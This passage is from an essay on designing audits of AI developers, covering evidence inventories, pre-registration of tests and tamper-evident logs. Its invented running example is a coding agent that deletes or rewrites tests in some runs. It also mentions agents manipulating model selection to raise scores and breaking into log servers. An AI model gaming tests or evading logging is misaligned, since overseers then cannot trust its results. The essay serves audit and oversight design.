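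Confidentiality gives an auditee another reason to withhold results. In a model that Jiang traces to Verrecchia (1983), everyone knows that a manager has information, but disclosing it carries a cost c, for example because rivals learn from it. If results are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and c is less than one half, an auditee in the manager's position withholds every result below 2c. At a cost of 0.1, it would withhold the worst fifth of results, even with a perfect inventory. The agreement should therefore lower the cost of disclosure as well as make silence more suspicious. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

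### Whether people are sceptical enough

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unravelling argument in a laboratory game. The sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or keep quiet, but could not misreport it. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the sender earned more when the guess was high. The receiver knew that the sender had a number, so in theory only a sender with a 1 should have kept quiet, and a receiver who saw nothing should have guessed 1.

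Senders revealed favourable numbers but withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about missing numbers unless they got repeated feedback, so senders were right to expect that withholding unfavourable numbers would benefit them.

The uniform model gives a rough idea of how much such leniency could let an auditee hide. Suppose everyone knows that a result exists, but half the readers treat a missing result as average and the other half draw the correct conclusion. An auditee that cares about the readers' average opinion will withhold every result below 1/3. An inventory won't prevent this, because the readers already know that the result exists. The auditee could hide just as much from fully rational readers who saw a 25% chance that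 no result existed.

Professional auditors may be more suspicious than people in a laboratory game, but they seldom get the feedback that helped the receivers, since they may never learn what an auditee held back. The people who read the published finding have even less practice. If the meaning of a gap is written down in advance, readers don't each have to work it out, and the auditee knows that it will not gain by withholding evidence.

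Smith also notes that companies forecast bad news more often than these models can explain, perhaps because managers want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they delay. An AI developer that expects the same auditor every year has a similar reason to disclose a bad result, but one that can change auditors or expects no further audits has less to lose by hiding it.

### Writing the inventory and pricing the gaps

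In the invented case, the inventory would list all 60,000 September runs by number, using the computing provider's bills rather than the developer's index. The agreement would count each unexplained missing log as a tampered run. If the developer deleted 304 logs of tampered runs to bring its rate below 1%, the auditor would add them back to the 596 tampered runs still in the package and get 900 out of 60,000, or 1.5%. The developer would have gained nothing. Under this rule, withholding a log is as bad for the developer as disclosing the worst result, an outcome that unravelling was supposed to produce without a contract.

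If the developer supplied only the 50,000 runs that finished within the time limit, with 400 cases of tampering, the auditor would count the 10,000 missing runs as tampering too and get a rate of 17.3%. This is the highest rate the evidence allows, not an estimate of the true rate. If all the missing runs were clean, the rate would be 0.7%, the lowest possible. The auditor should publish both figures and conclude that the developer has not established its claim.

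This rule can be hard on an honest developer. An agent that tampers in 0.6% of runs, or 360 of 60,000, comfortably meets the claim. But if a disk failure destroyed about 240 logs at random, counting all those runs as tampered would raise the rate to 1%. The agreement can allow for this by excusing losses that someone outside the company confirms, such as those caused by an outage that appears in the provider's records. The auditor would then assume that the lost runs had the same tampering rate as similar runs that survived. The comparison has to account for run length, because the agent tampers far more often in runs that time out.

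Lawyers call this kind of presumption an adverse inference. A court assumes that missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost or withheld it. Under US federal rules, a court can draw this inference about lost electronic records only if it finds that the party intended to deprive the other side of them. An auditor can rarely prove intent, but doesn't need to if the developer has accepted the presumption in advance.

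Financial auditors usually respond to a gap more mildly. They treat it as a scope limitation, a restriction that prevents them from gathering enough evidence, and they qualify their opinion or, in serious cases, decline to give one. An AI auditor needs both this response and the adverse inference, because a missing log can be counted as one tampered run, but a cancelled interview has no obvious numerical equivalent.

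| Evidence owed in the invented case | How the auditor knows it exists | What a gap means |
|---|---|---|
| Log of every September run | The provider's bills | Each unexplained gap counts as a tampered run |
| Settings of the harness on each day | The history of changes to its code | The auditor gives no finding for runs with unknown settings, and the claim about all runs fails |
| Definition of tampering and the program that applied it | The developer's summary depends on both | The auditor ignores the developer's percentage and labels a sample of runs afresh |
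| Every earlier analysis of the tampering rate | Interviews and internal reports | The published finding names the analysis and records the refusal |
| An interview with the engineer who wrote the filter | The company's staff list | The auditor treats the filter as unexplained and counts the runs it removed as missing |

A developer that drafts the inventory can still curate it by leaving out a test that nobody else has heard of, and for that test p stays as high as before. The auditor can reduce this risk by drawing on bills, code histories and other outside records, and by requiring a senior manager to sign a statement that the inventory is complete. If a test is then left out, a named manager has made a false statement, though the signature does not verify that the developer has reported everything it knows.

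### Widening the scope and talking to staff

No inventory can anticipate everything an auditor will find. When outside researchers investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's terms kept them from examining whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors be free to adjust the scope as issues emerge and set their own measures and criteria, instead of checking only those the company has chosen. The company should have a structured chance to correct factual errors without gaining influence over the conclusions.

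A workable clause would let the auditor extend the dates or add systems whenever evidence inside the scope points outside it. Suppose tampering in the September logs rises sharply after the 20th, when the developer switched to a new model. The auditor could then ask for October's logs, and the developer could not protect itself by closing the package at the end of September. A developer may reasonably fear an endless search, so the agreement can cap the extra hours and let the developer refuse a request in writing. The auditor would publish any refusal. Because each request would be for specific records, readers would have little reason to suppose that the records did not exist.

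Staff often know about evidence that leaves no trace in a package. An engineer can tell an auditor that the team ran a test in June, disliked the result and dropped it. In the terms of Dye's model, the conversation brings p for that test close to zero. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter on standards for independent evaluation. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, they urged companies to give several outside groups the same access as their own safety employees. Such access is of little use if employees think they could lose their jobs for answering frankly.

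### The dismissals at OpenAI

That concern became concrete in early October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak wrote that he had been the company's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that supplied two of the three outside investigators.

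In posts that appear in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. He said that "talking to METR was my job" and believed the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni similarly said that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

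OpenAI rejects this account. Its research leaders wrote on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, along with a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. Their statement, reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, denies that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and remained committed to placing them inside the company.

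The public evidence does not settle the matter. OpenAI has not identified the information or explained how the researchers mishandled it. The researchers say nobody spelled out the allegation to them, so they cannot rebut it. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sides with them, partly because of OpenAI's record in earlier disputes, but he accepts that OpenAI could have legal, ethical and practical reasons not to explain a justified dismissal.

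An audit agreement has to deal with the risk that employees whose work includes talking to an auditor may break confidentiality rules in the process, if OpenAI is right, and with the risk that a company can use such rules to punish candour, if the researchers are right. In their letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the three researchers asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

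The agreement could name the staff the auditor may approach and the material they may share, and appoint someone to decide doubtful cases quickly and in writing. It should let the auditor interview people without a manager present. It should also bar retaliation for answers within those limits and require the company to tell the auditor when it removes any of the named staff from the work. The company could still dismiss someone for real misconduct, but the auditor would have a record against which to judge its explanation.

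### What can compel disclosure now

Developers have usually given outsiders access to non-public information under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues offer a common scale for such contracts, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They place the best current practice at AAL-1 and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers, meaning those whose systems are no more than about a year behind the best. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on company statements and assess the organisation as a whole. At AAL-4 an auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. The levels have no legal force, but an agreement could require the published finding to give a company a lower level if it withholds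 listed evidence.

California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. Senate Bill 813 creates a voluntary, state-recognised class of independent verification organisations, and Assembly Bill 1405 requires auditors to register if they assess compliance with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that registration becomes mandatory on 1 January 2029, although a later order by Governor Gavin Newsom brought some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year. Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial or other interest would be likely to impair their objectivity. They must cover scope, results and supporting documentation in their reports, and keep their files for at least ten years.

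These rules govern the auditor far more than the auditee. Mondaq notes that they do not require developers to get an audit to do business in California, although an audit can reduce a company's legal liability. A developer that dislikes an auditor's inventory can therefore look for a less demanding auditor. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that wanted a top rating for their packages of loans could take them to a more compliant rating agency. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the registration law, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had admitted being careful because they want companies to let them back in.

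Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend whether the state should require evaluators inside the companies that build the most powerful systems, and whether it should define an adequate audit. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. A specific inventory of the evidence owed would at least raise that minimum.

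An earlier California law, SB 53, protects whistleblowers who report serious risks, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But an engineer who tells an auditor about a discarded test may not be reporting a serious risk, so the agreement needs its own ban on retaliation.

The safety chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary. Developers that sign it agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and finds none.

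The EU's AI Act comes closer to lowering p by law. It requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically and their providers to keep the logs for at least six months, so an auditor would know the logs should exist. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Writing software is not on the list, so the coding agent's developer would owe the 60,000 logs only if it had agreed to supply them.

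## Registering models, tests and runs before the results are known

An inventory lists the evidence an auditee must provide for a claim, but the auditee may have chosen the claim after running many tests and keeping the one that went well. The evidence can then mislead even if every record is genuine and unaltered. The usual remedy is pre-registration, in which the auditee files the model, the test plan and the pass criteria with an outsider before anyone knows the results. Medical researchers have registered clinical trials this way for about two decades, with mixed success.

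### Luck and the number of attempts

Suppose the invented coding agent tampers in 1.5% of runs and the developer tests it in batches of 1,200. A batch passes if it contains fewer than 12 cases of tampering, which is 1%. The average batch contains 18, but about one batch in 20 will pass by luck. Now suppose the developer tries 20 configurations, with different instructions or time limits, and none of them changes how often the agent tampers. The chance that at least one passes is

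1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

or 64%. With 45 configurations it is 90%. The developer can then hand over the 1,200 logs of a passing batch, and every hash and signature will verify.

An auditor who knew about all 20 attempts could easily allow for them by recognizing that luck alone would produce one pass on average. The auditor could also set a stricter limit, giving each batch at most a 0.25% chance of passing by luck (5% divided by 20). Here, that would lower the limit from 11 cases of tampering to six. But an auditor who sees only the passing batch cannot tell from it that the other 19 exist.

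Researchers described a similar effect, the winner's curse, in 1971. In auctions of oil leases, the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the oil. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies this to leaderboards (public rankings of AI models) and finds that the effect can occur without cheating. Even if every model takes an unseen test exactly once, ranking them by score selects for good luck as well as ability.

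### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested several unreleased variants there at once and published a score only for the one they released. It counted 27 variants from Meta shortly before the release of Llama 4, and another 16 from Meta on the site's leaderboard for models that read images. It counted ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

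The researchers entered two identical copies of one model to see what a company could gain. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which made these models and competes on the leaderboard.

The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues give a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena, the site's operator, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures came from an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that this would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived. It also said that any company could test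 variants, as far as capacity allowed. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes the gain from picking a better variant with the gain from luck, and that only the gain from luck is misleading. Picking a better variant improves the company's product, and helping it choose is part of a benchmark's job.

That distinction is sound, and the experiment with identical copies gives a rough idea of how much was luck. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is the usual 95% range, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average, which is more than LMArena's estimate but far less than 100. LMArena also objected, correctly, that the two copies differed by no more than the expected noise. That does not answer the criticism, because a company exploits noise when it picks the best of many scores. The blogger Simon Willison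 was disappointed that LMArena's first response skipped over the unpublished scores, which would have helped people judge how well each company was doing.

According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies may still test several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw them. But Arena marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes come in, and once it starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test or hold back the score. Fresh votes are a good way to correct for lucky scores. An audit package usually has no fresh data because its logs end on a fixed date, so the auditor needs either new runs of the chosen configuration or a reliable count of the attempts.

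Nobody can tell from a published score how many variants a company tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore calculate how many hidden variants there could be before a model's lead no longer counts as statistical evidence. That number depends on how alike the variants are, because near-copies make mostly the same mistakes and offer fewer chances of a lucky score. In their examples, 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. They also examined 394 claims that one model on another leaderboard was better than the next. For 391 of these, the lead was too small to count as statistical evidence even if the company had tried only one variant. One of the other three claims would lose its statistical support if the company had tried three.

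### Choosing among honestly trained models

An auditee can also choose among models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular cases. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, study what happens when someone with a stake in the answer makes that choice. In soft manipulation, the developer trains many plausible models, varying ordinary things such as the settings or the random starting point, and keeps the one that gives the answer it wants. In hard manipulation, it trains one model and then edits the numbers inside it. Chou and colleagues set out which of the two an auditor could identify at each level of access:

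| What the auditor receives | Hard manipulation | Soft manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and the model's outputs | Passes | Passes |
| The above, and the chance to query the model | Passes | Passes |
| The above, and the training data and code | Identified | Passes |
| The above, and a pre-registered plan | Identified | Identified |

An auditor who has the code and data can detect hard manipulation by retraining the model, which produces the original, unedited version. Retraining does not reveal soft manipulation, because the chosen model did come from the disclosed code and data. Only a plan written before the search can show that the developer looked at other models and rejected them.

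Chou and colleagues tested both methods on four datasets often used in fairness research. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the actual outcome, and required every manipulated model to score within 1% of an honest analyst's choice. For hard manipulation, they used models that sort each person into one "leaf" in each of many decision trees and add up the leaves' values. When a model has enough leaves, someone can change their values so that the changes add up for one person and cancel out for everyone else. Targeting one person at a time, this method could reverse the decision for all but one of the people in the data used for scoring.

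For soft manipulation, they trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models per dataset and looked for any that would reverse the decision about a given person. They found one for 4.6% of people in a census dataset on income, 12.8% of applicants for home-equity credit, 38.4% of criminal defendants and 48.5% of applicants for credit in Germany, though the German group had only 200 people. These figures fell to 3.4%, 9.3%, 22.9% and 35.0% when the models also had to pass further checks of accuracy and, where possible, fairness between groups.

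The choice of model can also change an overall estimate. Chou and colleagues used records of 17,910 days of wildfire in California to estimate what share of the risk of extreme growth was due to climate change. A company facing a lawsuit over its emissions would have reason to prefer a low estimate. The honest analyst's model gave 0.32. Soft manipulation could give anything from −0.11 to 0.48, and a negative figure would mean that climate change had made such growth less likely. Hard manipulation could push the figure down to an absurd −15.3. With the further checks, soft manipulation still gave figures from 0.01 to 0.32.

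The table is based on reasoning about what auditors could detect, not on a trial with real auditors, and it assumes that developers avoid outright lies. The experiments used tabular data, and language models may behave differently. The bottom row also holds only if the plan specifies how the developer will choose among the registered models. A developer that registers 2,500 models without such a rule can still pick the most convenient one.

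Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards and found that none requires pre-registration, although some researchers register their studies voluntarily. They also warn that an AI coding agent told to improve a score might carry out either kind of manipulation without its developer noticing.

### What to register and who should hold it

A register entry should close off each choice that the developer could otherwise make after seeing the results. In the invented case, the developer might lodge this entry on 31 August:

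| What the entry fixes | Entry for the September runs | What the developer can no longer do unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the model's weights and settings | Report results from a better-behaved version |
| Tests | Versions of the harness, the tasks and the program that labels tampering | Replace tasks on which the agent often cheats |
| Definition | Deleting, skipping or rewriting a test without permission | Count only deletions and report 0.6% |
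| Run budget | One configuration, all runs from 1 to 30 September, planned at 60,000 | Stop after a good week or try again |
| Exclusions | Only runs lost to faults at the computing provider | Drop the 10,000 runs that timed out |
| Pass criterion | Tampering in fewer than 1% of all runs | Move the threshold |

The entry gives the auditor something to compare the package with. If the developer hands over 50,000 runs and a rate of 0.8%, the auditor can see from the entry that the time limit was not among the agreed exclusions. The entry does not prove that the developer ran the model it registered, which takes separate evidence.

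Someone other than the developer has to hold the register, for the same reason that someone else has to hold a hash. The auditor or a registry shared by several auditors is a natural choice. The holder should record when each entry arrives and refuse to replace any entry. If the developer needs to change the plan, it can add a new entry that explains why.

A plan may need to stay secret until the last run, because the developer may not want rivals to see it and an agent that learns the tests in advance could prepare for them. The developer can publish only a commitment to the plan and let the auditor read the full text in confidence. The auditor should read it straight away, because a vague plan can't be fixed once the results are known. The holder can then open the entry to the public on an agreed date after the last run, whatever the results.

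### Registering many plans and opening one

Commitments make it easier for a developer to cheat by disclosing only a successful run. The developer could commit to 20 plans, each for a slightly different configuration, run them all and open only the one that passed. Outsiders would see a plan validly dated before the test and a result that met its criterion. They would not know that the other 19 commitments concerned the same claim, because a commitment hides its contents until it is opened.

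Yamada (2018), in *How to Crack Pre-registration*, calls this "overissuing" and notes that reviewers can hardly detect it unless they know everything a researcher has registered. The remedy is a register in which the developer must open every entry. The register's holder numbers the entries in sequence, and the published finding lists every number with its result. An entry that the developer refuses to open counts as a failed test. In the example, readers would see one pass and 19 failures.

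The agreement must also name a single register, or the developer could spread its plans over several. This happens in medical research even without any sign of intent to deceive. For one drug trial, a team checking journal articles found three different lists of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol.

A numbered register shows only the tests that someone registered. Yamada describes researchers who repeat an experiment until it works, or who finish it and then register the plan as if they had not started. He considers the second practice impossible for journals to detect, since anyone can change the date on a data file. *Campbell’s Law Explains the Replication Crisis* warns that this practice will spread if registration becomes a way to earn credit. An auditor of AI systems has somewhat better means of detection. If a developer runs a 1,200-run test twenty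 times and registers it once, the computing provider's bills will show all 24,000 runs. A developer that owns its computers can hide the extra runs more easily, so the auditor could require it to repeat the test on new tasks, much as Yamada recommends that outside laboratories repeat registered studies.

### Evidence from clinical trials

Antidepressant trials are an unusually good test of what registration achieves, because the US drug regulator, the FDA, has a fuller record to compare with the published one. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the FDA the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials. The FDA also receives the plans before the trials begin, so a company cannot easily hide a trial from it or change what the trial was meant to measure.

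Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, compared the FDA's trial records with medical journals. The FDA had 74 trials of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2002. Journals accurately reported almost all the positive trials, but only 4 of the 37 that were not positive. The published trials therefore made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did, with an average effect of 0.41 rather than 0.31 standard deviations of patients' depression scores. The FDA's figures were lower for every drug, by 10% to 41%, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*.

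Many of the disappointing trials were still reported in some form. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found that 32 of the 74 trials never had an article of their own, but 23 of those 32 appeared in papers that combined several trials, usually to answer a different question. A developer could similarly hide a bad month in a yearly average, so the audit finding should give a separate result for each register entry.

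For four newer drugs, approved between 2008 and 2013, journals accurately reported 7 of 15 trials that were not positive, or 47%, up from 11%. Six were never published. The other two were published only in a joint paper, which reached a positive result because it didn't use the planned method to deal with patients who dropped out. The exaggeration of the drugs' effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and disappeared when the researchers counted only doses the FDA had clearly approved.

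In the years between the two groups of drugs, leading journals began to require registration for publication, and Congress made it a legal duty. Turner and colleagues think these changes played a major part in the improvement, but they accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of it anyway. The newer group is also small, and the authorities had barely enforced the law, leaving more than $5 billion in fines uncollected.

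A plan also does little good if nobody compares it with the report. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, and found undisclosed departures from the plan in 58. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without disclosing that they were new.

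The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could compare the documents, but the comparison had taken the team between one and seven hours per trial. Few readers of an audit report will spend that long either. The auditor's contract should therefore include payment for the comparison, and the auditor, acting more like the FDA than a journal, should withhold a favourable finding when the developer cannot explain a difference.

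### Vague plans, trial runs and exploration

Editors who disagreed with Goldacre's team complained, with some reason, that registry entries were often vague. A developer that promises to "measure test tampering under realistic conditions", for example, has ruled out almost nothing. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* compared 53 plans written on a structured form, which had detailed instructions and a check for completeness, to 53 written on a form that let researchers decide what to include. The structured plans left less room for convenient choices later, but still left some. An auditor can go further and refuse an entry until it is specific enough for a second person to calculate the result from the logs without asking the developer.

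A developer also needs trial runs before it can write a sensible plan, if only to check that the harness works. These do no harm if the developer lists them as trial runs and leaves them out of the final result. Suppose it tries 20 configurations, picks the best and registers one new batch of 1,200 runs. If the best configuration did well only by luck, the new batch has the same 5% chance of passing as it would without the trials. The 64% chance returns only if the developer can reuse the trial data or repeat the final test until it passes.

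Registration can leave room for exploration, though some researchers fear that it discourages it. The reporting rules that Goldacre's team applied allow any change that the authors disclose. This addresses the concern of editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine*, who wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", since researchers often learn during a trial that their plan was flawed. Audits of AI systems can follow the same rule. If staff looking through the logs discover that the agent has begun to disable tests in a way nobody foresaw, they should report it at once, and the auditor should publish it as an unplanned finding. A reassuring discovery deserves more caution, because the developer could have looked in many places before finding it. A new registered test can check whether it holds.

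Registration works less well for products that change every week. Chou and colleagues recommend it for one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in court, but think that developers of constantly updated models cannot always foresee what they will need to measure. Chou and colleagues suggest keeping a dated copy of each version of those models. If a customer later disputes what the coding agent did in run 31,207, the auditor can examine the model that made the change instead of a newer one that may behave better.

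## Keeping logs that cannot be altered, cut or forked unnoticed

A register entry fixes the plan for the September runs, but the developer holds the logs for weeks before an auditor sees them. In that time it could edit some entries, delete others, or keep two versions of the log and decide later which one to show. Cryptographic methods developed since the early 1990s can expose such tampering as long as someone outside the company holds a few short values, but they cannot reveal a run that was never logged.

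### Hash chains

Suppose the harness adds one entry to the log for each run, and call the entries e_1, e_2 and so on. It starts from a fixed value h_0 and computes

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

where || again means "joined end to end". A change to run 31,207 alters its value and every later one, up to the last, which is called the head. Deleting, inserting or reordering entries also changes the head. An auditor who kept the 32-byte head from 30 September can therefore recompute the chain in December and detect a change to any of the 60,000 entries. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves that anyone who finds two different lists of entries with the same head has in effect broken the hash function.

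Like any hash, the head offers little protection if the developer holds the only copy. The developer can relabel 301 tampered runs as clean, recompute the later hashes in about a second, and hand over an equally valid new chain. Cutting off the end is even easier, because every value in the chain was the head at some point. If the agent tampers heavily on 30 September, the developer can delete that day's 2,000 entries and present h_58000 as the head without recomputing anything.

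### Outside timestamps and disposable keys

The simplest fix is to send the head to an outside timestamping service every night. Once the service has signed it, the developer cannot alter earlier entries without contradicting a value it no longer controls. The developer can still alter entries made since the last timestamp, which cover up to 2,000 runs with a nightly timestamp and about 83 with an hourly one.

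Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey dealt with a related danger in the late 1990s, that an intruder takes over the machine that keeps the log. *NovaFabric* (2026), a proposal for sealing records of AI agents' work, traces its own design back to theirs. In their approach, the machine and a trusted outsider share a secret key at the start. The machine uses the key to compute an authentication code for the first entry, a short value that nobody can produce without the key. It then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one:

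k_(i+1) = H(k_i)

An intruder who breaks in at entry 40,000 finds the current key and can forge everything from then on. But the intruder cannot reverse the hash function to recover earlier keys, and so cannot produce a valid code for an altered earlier entry. The outsider kept the first key and can derive all the others from it, so will notice that the altered entry's code doesn't match. The intruder can cut off the end of the log but cannot add valid entries after the cut, because the machine has already erased the key for the next entry.

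This method, known as forward security, works better against an agent that breaks into the log server than against the developer. The developer set up the machine and could have kept a copy of the first key, which would let it rewrite the whole log. An auditor who holds the first key could also forge entries, so the codes would not convince anyone else. Signatures with private keys that change in a similar way would let the auditor check entries without being able to forge them, but the developer could still keep its first key.

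### Merkle trees and their proofs

Hash chains are also inefficient for checking a single run. To confirm that run 31,207 belongs to a chain of 50,000 entries, an auditor needs data on all 18,793 runs that follow it. Even if each entry is only a 32-byte hash of that run's full log, this is about 600 kilobytes, compared with 512 bytes for a Merkle tree.

To build the tree, the developer hashes each run's log to make a row of "leaves". It then hashes the leaves in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value remains, the root. With four runs whose hashes are a, b, c and d, the tree is

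p = H(a || b), q = H(c || d), root = H(p || q)

To prove that the third run is in the tree, the developer gives the auditor its log together with d and p. The auditor hashes the log to get c, combines c with d to get q, and combines p with q to get the root. If the result matches the root the auditor already holds, the log is in the tree, unaltered. This is an inclusion proof. It takes one hash per level, and each extra level doubles the number of runs the tree can hold. Sixteen levels are enough for 65,536 runs, so an inclusion proof for one run among 50,000 takes 16 hashes of 32 bytes, or 512 bytes.

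A consistency proof shows that a later tree only adds to an earlier one. Suppose the log holds four runs on Monday and eight on Tuesday. Tuesday's root is the hash of Monday's root joined to a value s, which covers the four new runs. The developer gives s to the auditor, who joins it to Monday's root and hashes the result. If this produces Tuesday's root, Monday's runs are all still there, unchanged and in the same order. Other log sizes can require more hashes, but never more than 17 for a log of 60,000 runs.

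Crosby and Wallach designed efficient logs of this kind in 2009. According to *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for recording what AI agents do on a computer, their design needed only 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events. The best-known application is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Anyone can search these logs for fraudulently obtained certificates, and consistency proofs stop a log's operator from removing them unnoticed. *Right to History* reports that the system now protects billions of certificates.

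A signed root should state how many entries it covers, because logs of different lengths can otherwise have the same root. The software for *Agent Flight Recorder* repeats the last leaf when the number of leaves is not a power of two, so a tree of three entries has the same root as a tree of four in which the last two are identical. Its entries also carry sequence numbers, which would expose the repetition, but a signed count removes the ambiguity directly.

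### Showing different logs to different readers

Consistency proofs show that a single tree has only been added to, but the operator, meaning whoever runs the log, could keep two trees. A customer who complains about run 31,207 gets a proof that the original record is in the first tree. The auditor gets roots from the second tree, where the record of that run shows no problem. Each tree grows properly from night to night, so every proof passes. Cryptographers call this equivocation, or a fork.

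Timestamps do not prevent a log from being forked, because the timestamping service will sign both roots. Kao's proof does not rule out forks either, although the paper calls the property it establishes "non-equivocation". The proof rules out two different lists with the same head, but a forked log has two heads. Two readers who were given different versions can discover the fork only by comparing what they hold.

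Witnesses make that comparison routine. A witness is an independent party that keeps the last root it signed. The operator must supply a consistency proof from that root to any new root it wants signed. An honest witness that has signed a root from the first tree will refuse one from the second, because no consistency proof can connect them. Readers accept only roots that carry the witness's signature. The witness sees only hashes, so a university or a customers' association could do the job without access to the confidential logs.

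With several witnesses, one dishonest or hacked witness need not be enough to allow a fork. Suppose there are five and readers require three signatures. Two conflicting roots need six signatures between them, so at least one witness must sign both. In general, with n witnesses and k required signatures, a fork needs at least 2k − n witnesses to sign twice. Requiring more signatures makes a fork harder but also makes it easier for absent witnesses to halt the log:

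| Signatures required from five witnesses | Witnesses who must sign twice for a fork | Absent witnesses who halt the log |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

These numbers mean little if the developer controls some of the witnesses. Abak therefore requires a witness to have a different identity and key from the party that writes the log, and the verifier must have explicitly accepted the witness as independent. Different keys alone are not enough, because one party can hold many.

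### SCITT, a general standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, has extended the idea behind Certificate Transparency to other kinds of signed statement. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe the result, SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (RFC 9943). For simplicity, they cover only software supply chains, but they say SCITT can apply to any other kind of supply chain.

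Each night, the developer in the invented case would sign a statement containing the root of that day's runs. It would send the statement to a transparency service, which checks the signature, applies its admission rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt. The receipt is a signed inclusion proof, so the auditor can check it months later without contacting the service. The service must put its admission rules in the same log and give auditors enough information to repeat its checks. A statement can contain a hash instead of the data, which keeps the developer's logs confidential.

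The standard requires the service to keep one append-only history for everyone, but it leaves the security of particular data structures to other documents. It also requires inclusion proofs but makes consistency proofs optional. An audit agreement should therefore explicitly ask for consistency proofs and witnesses. It should also cover the theft of a service's signing key, because the standard allows the service to roll its log back to a point before the theft. After a rollback, the developer would have to register the lost statements again, using the copies and receipts that the auditor already holds.

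### When a blockchain adds anything

A public blockchain can also hold the roots, and many proposals for AI audit logs use one. *Agent Flight Recorder* compares five ways of fixing a root outside the log. It concludes that a blockchain is worth having when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral intermediary, for example when one company's agent passed a task to another's and the result caused harm. For internal audits, it considers a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite sufficient. When parties have agreed on an auditor, a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler.

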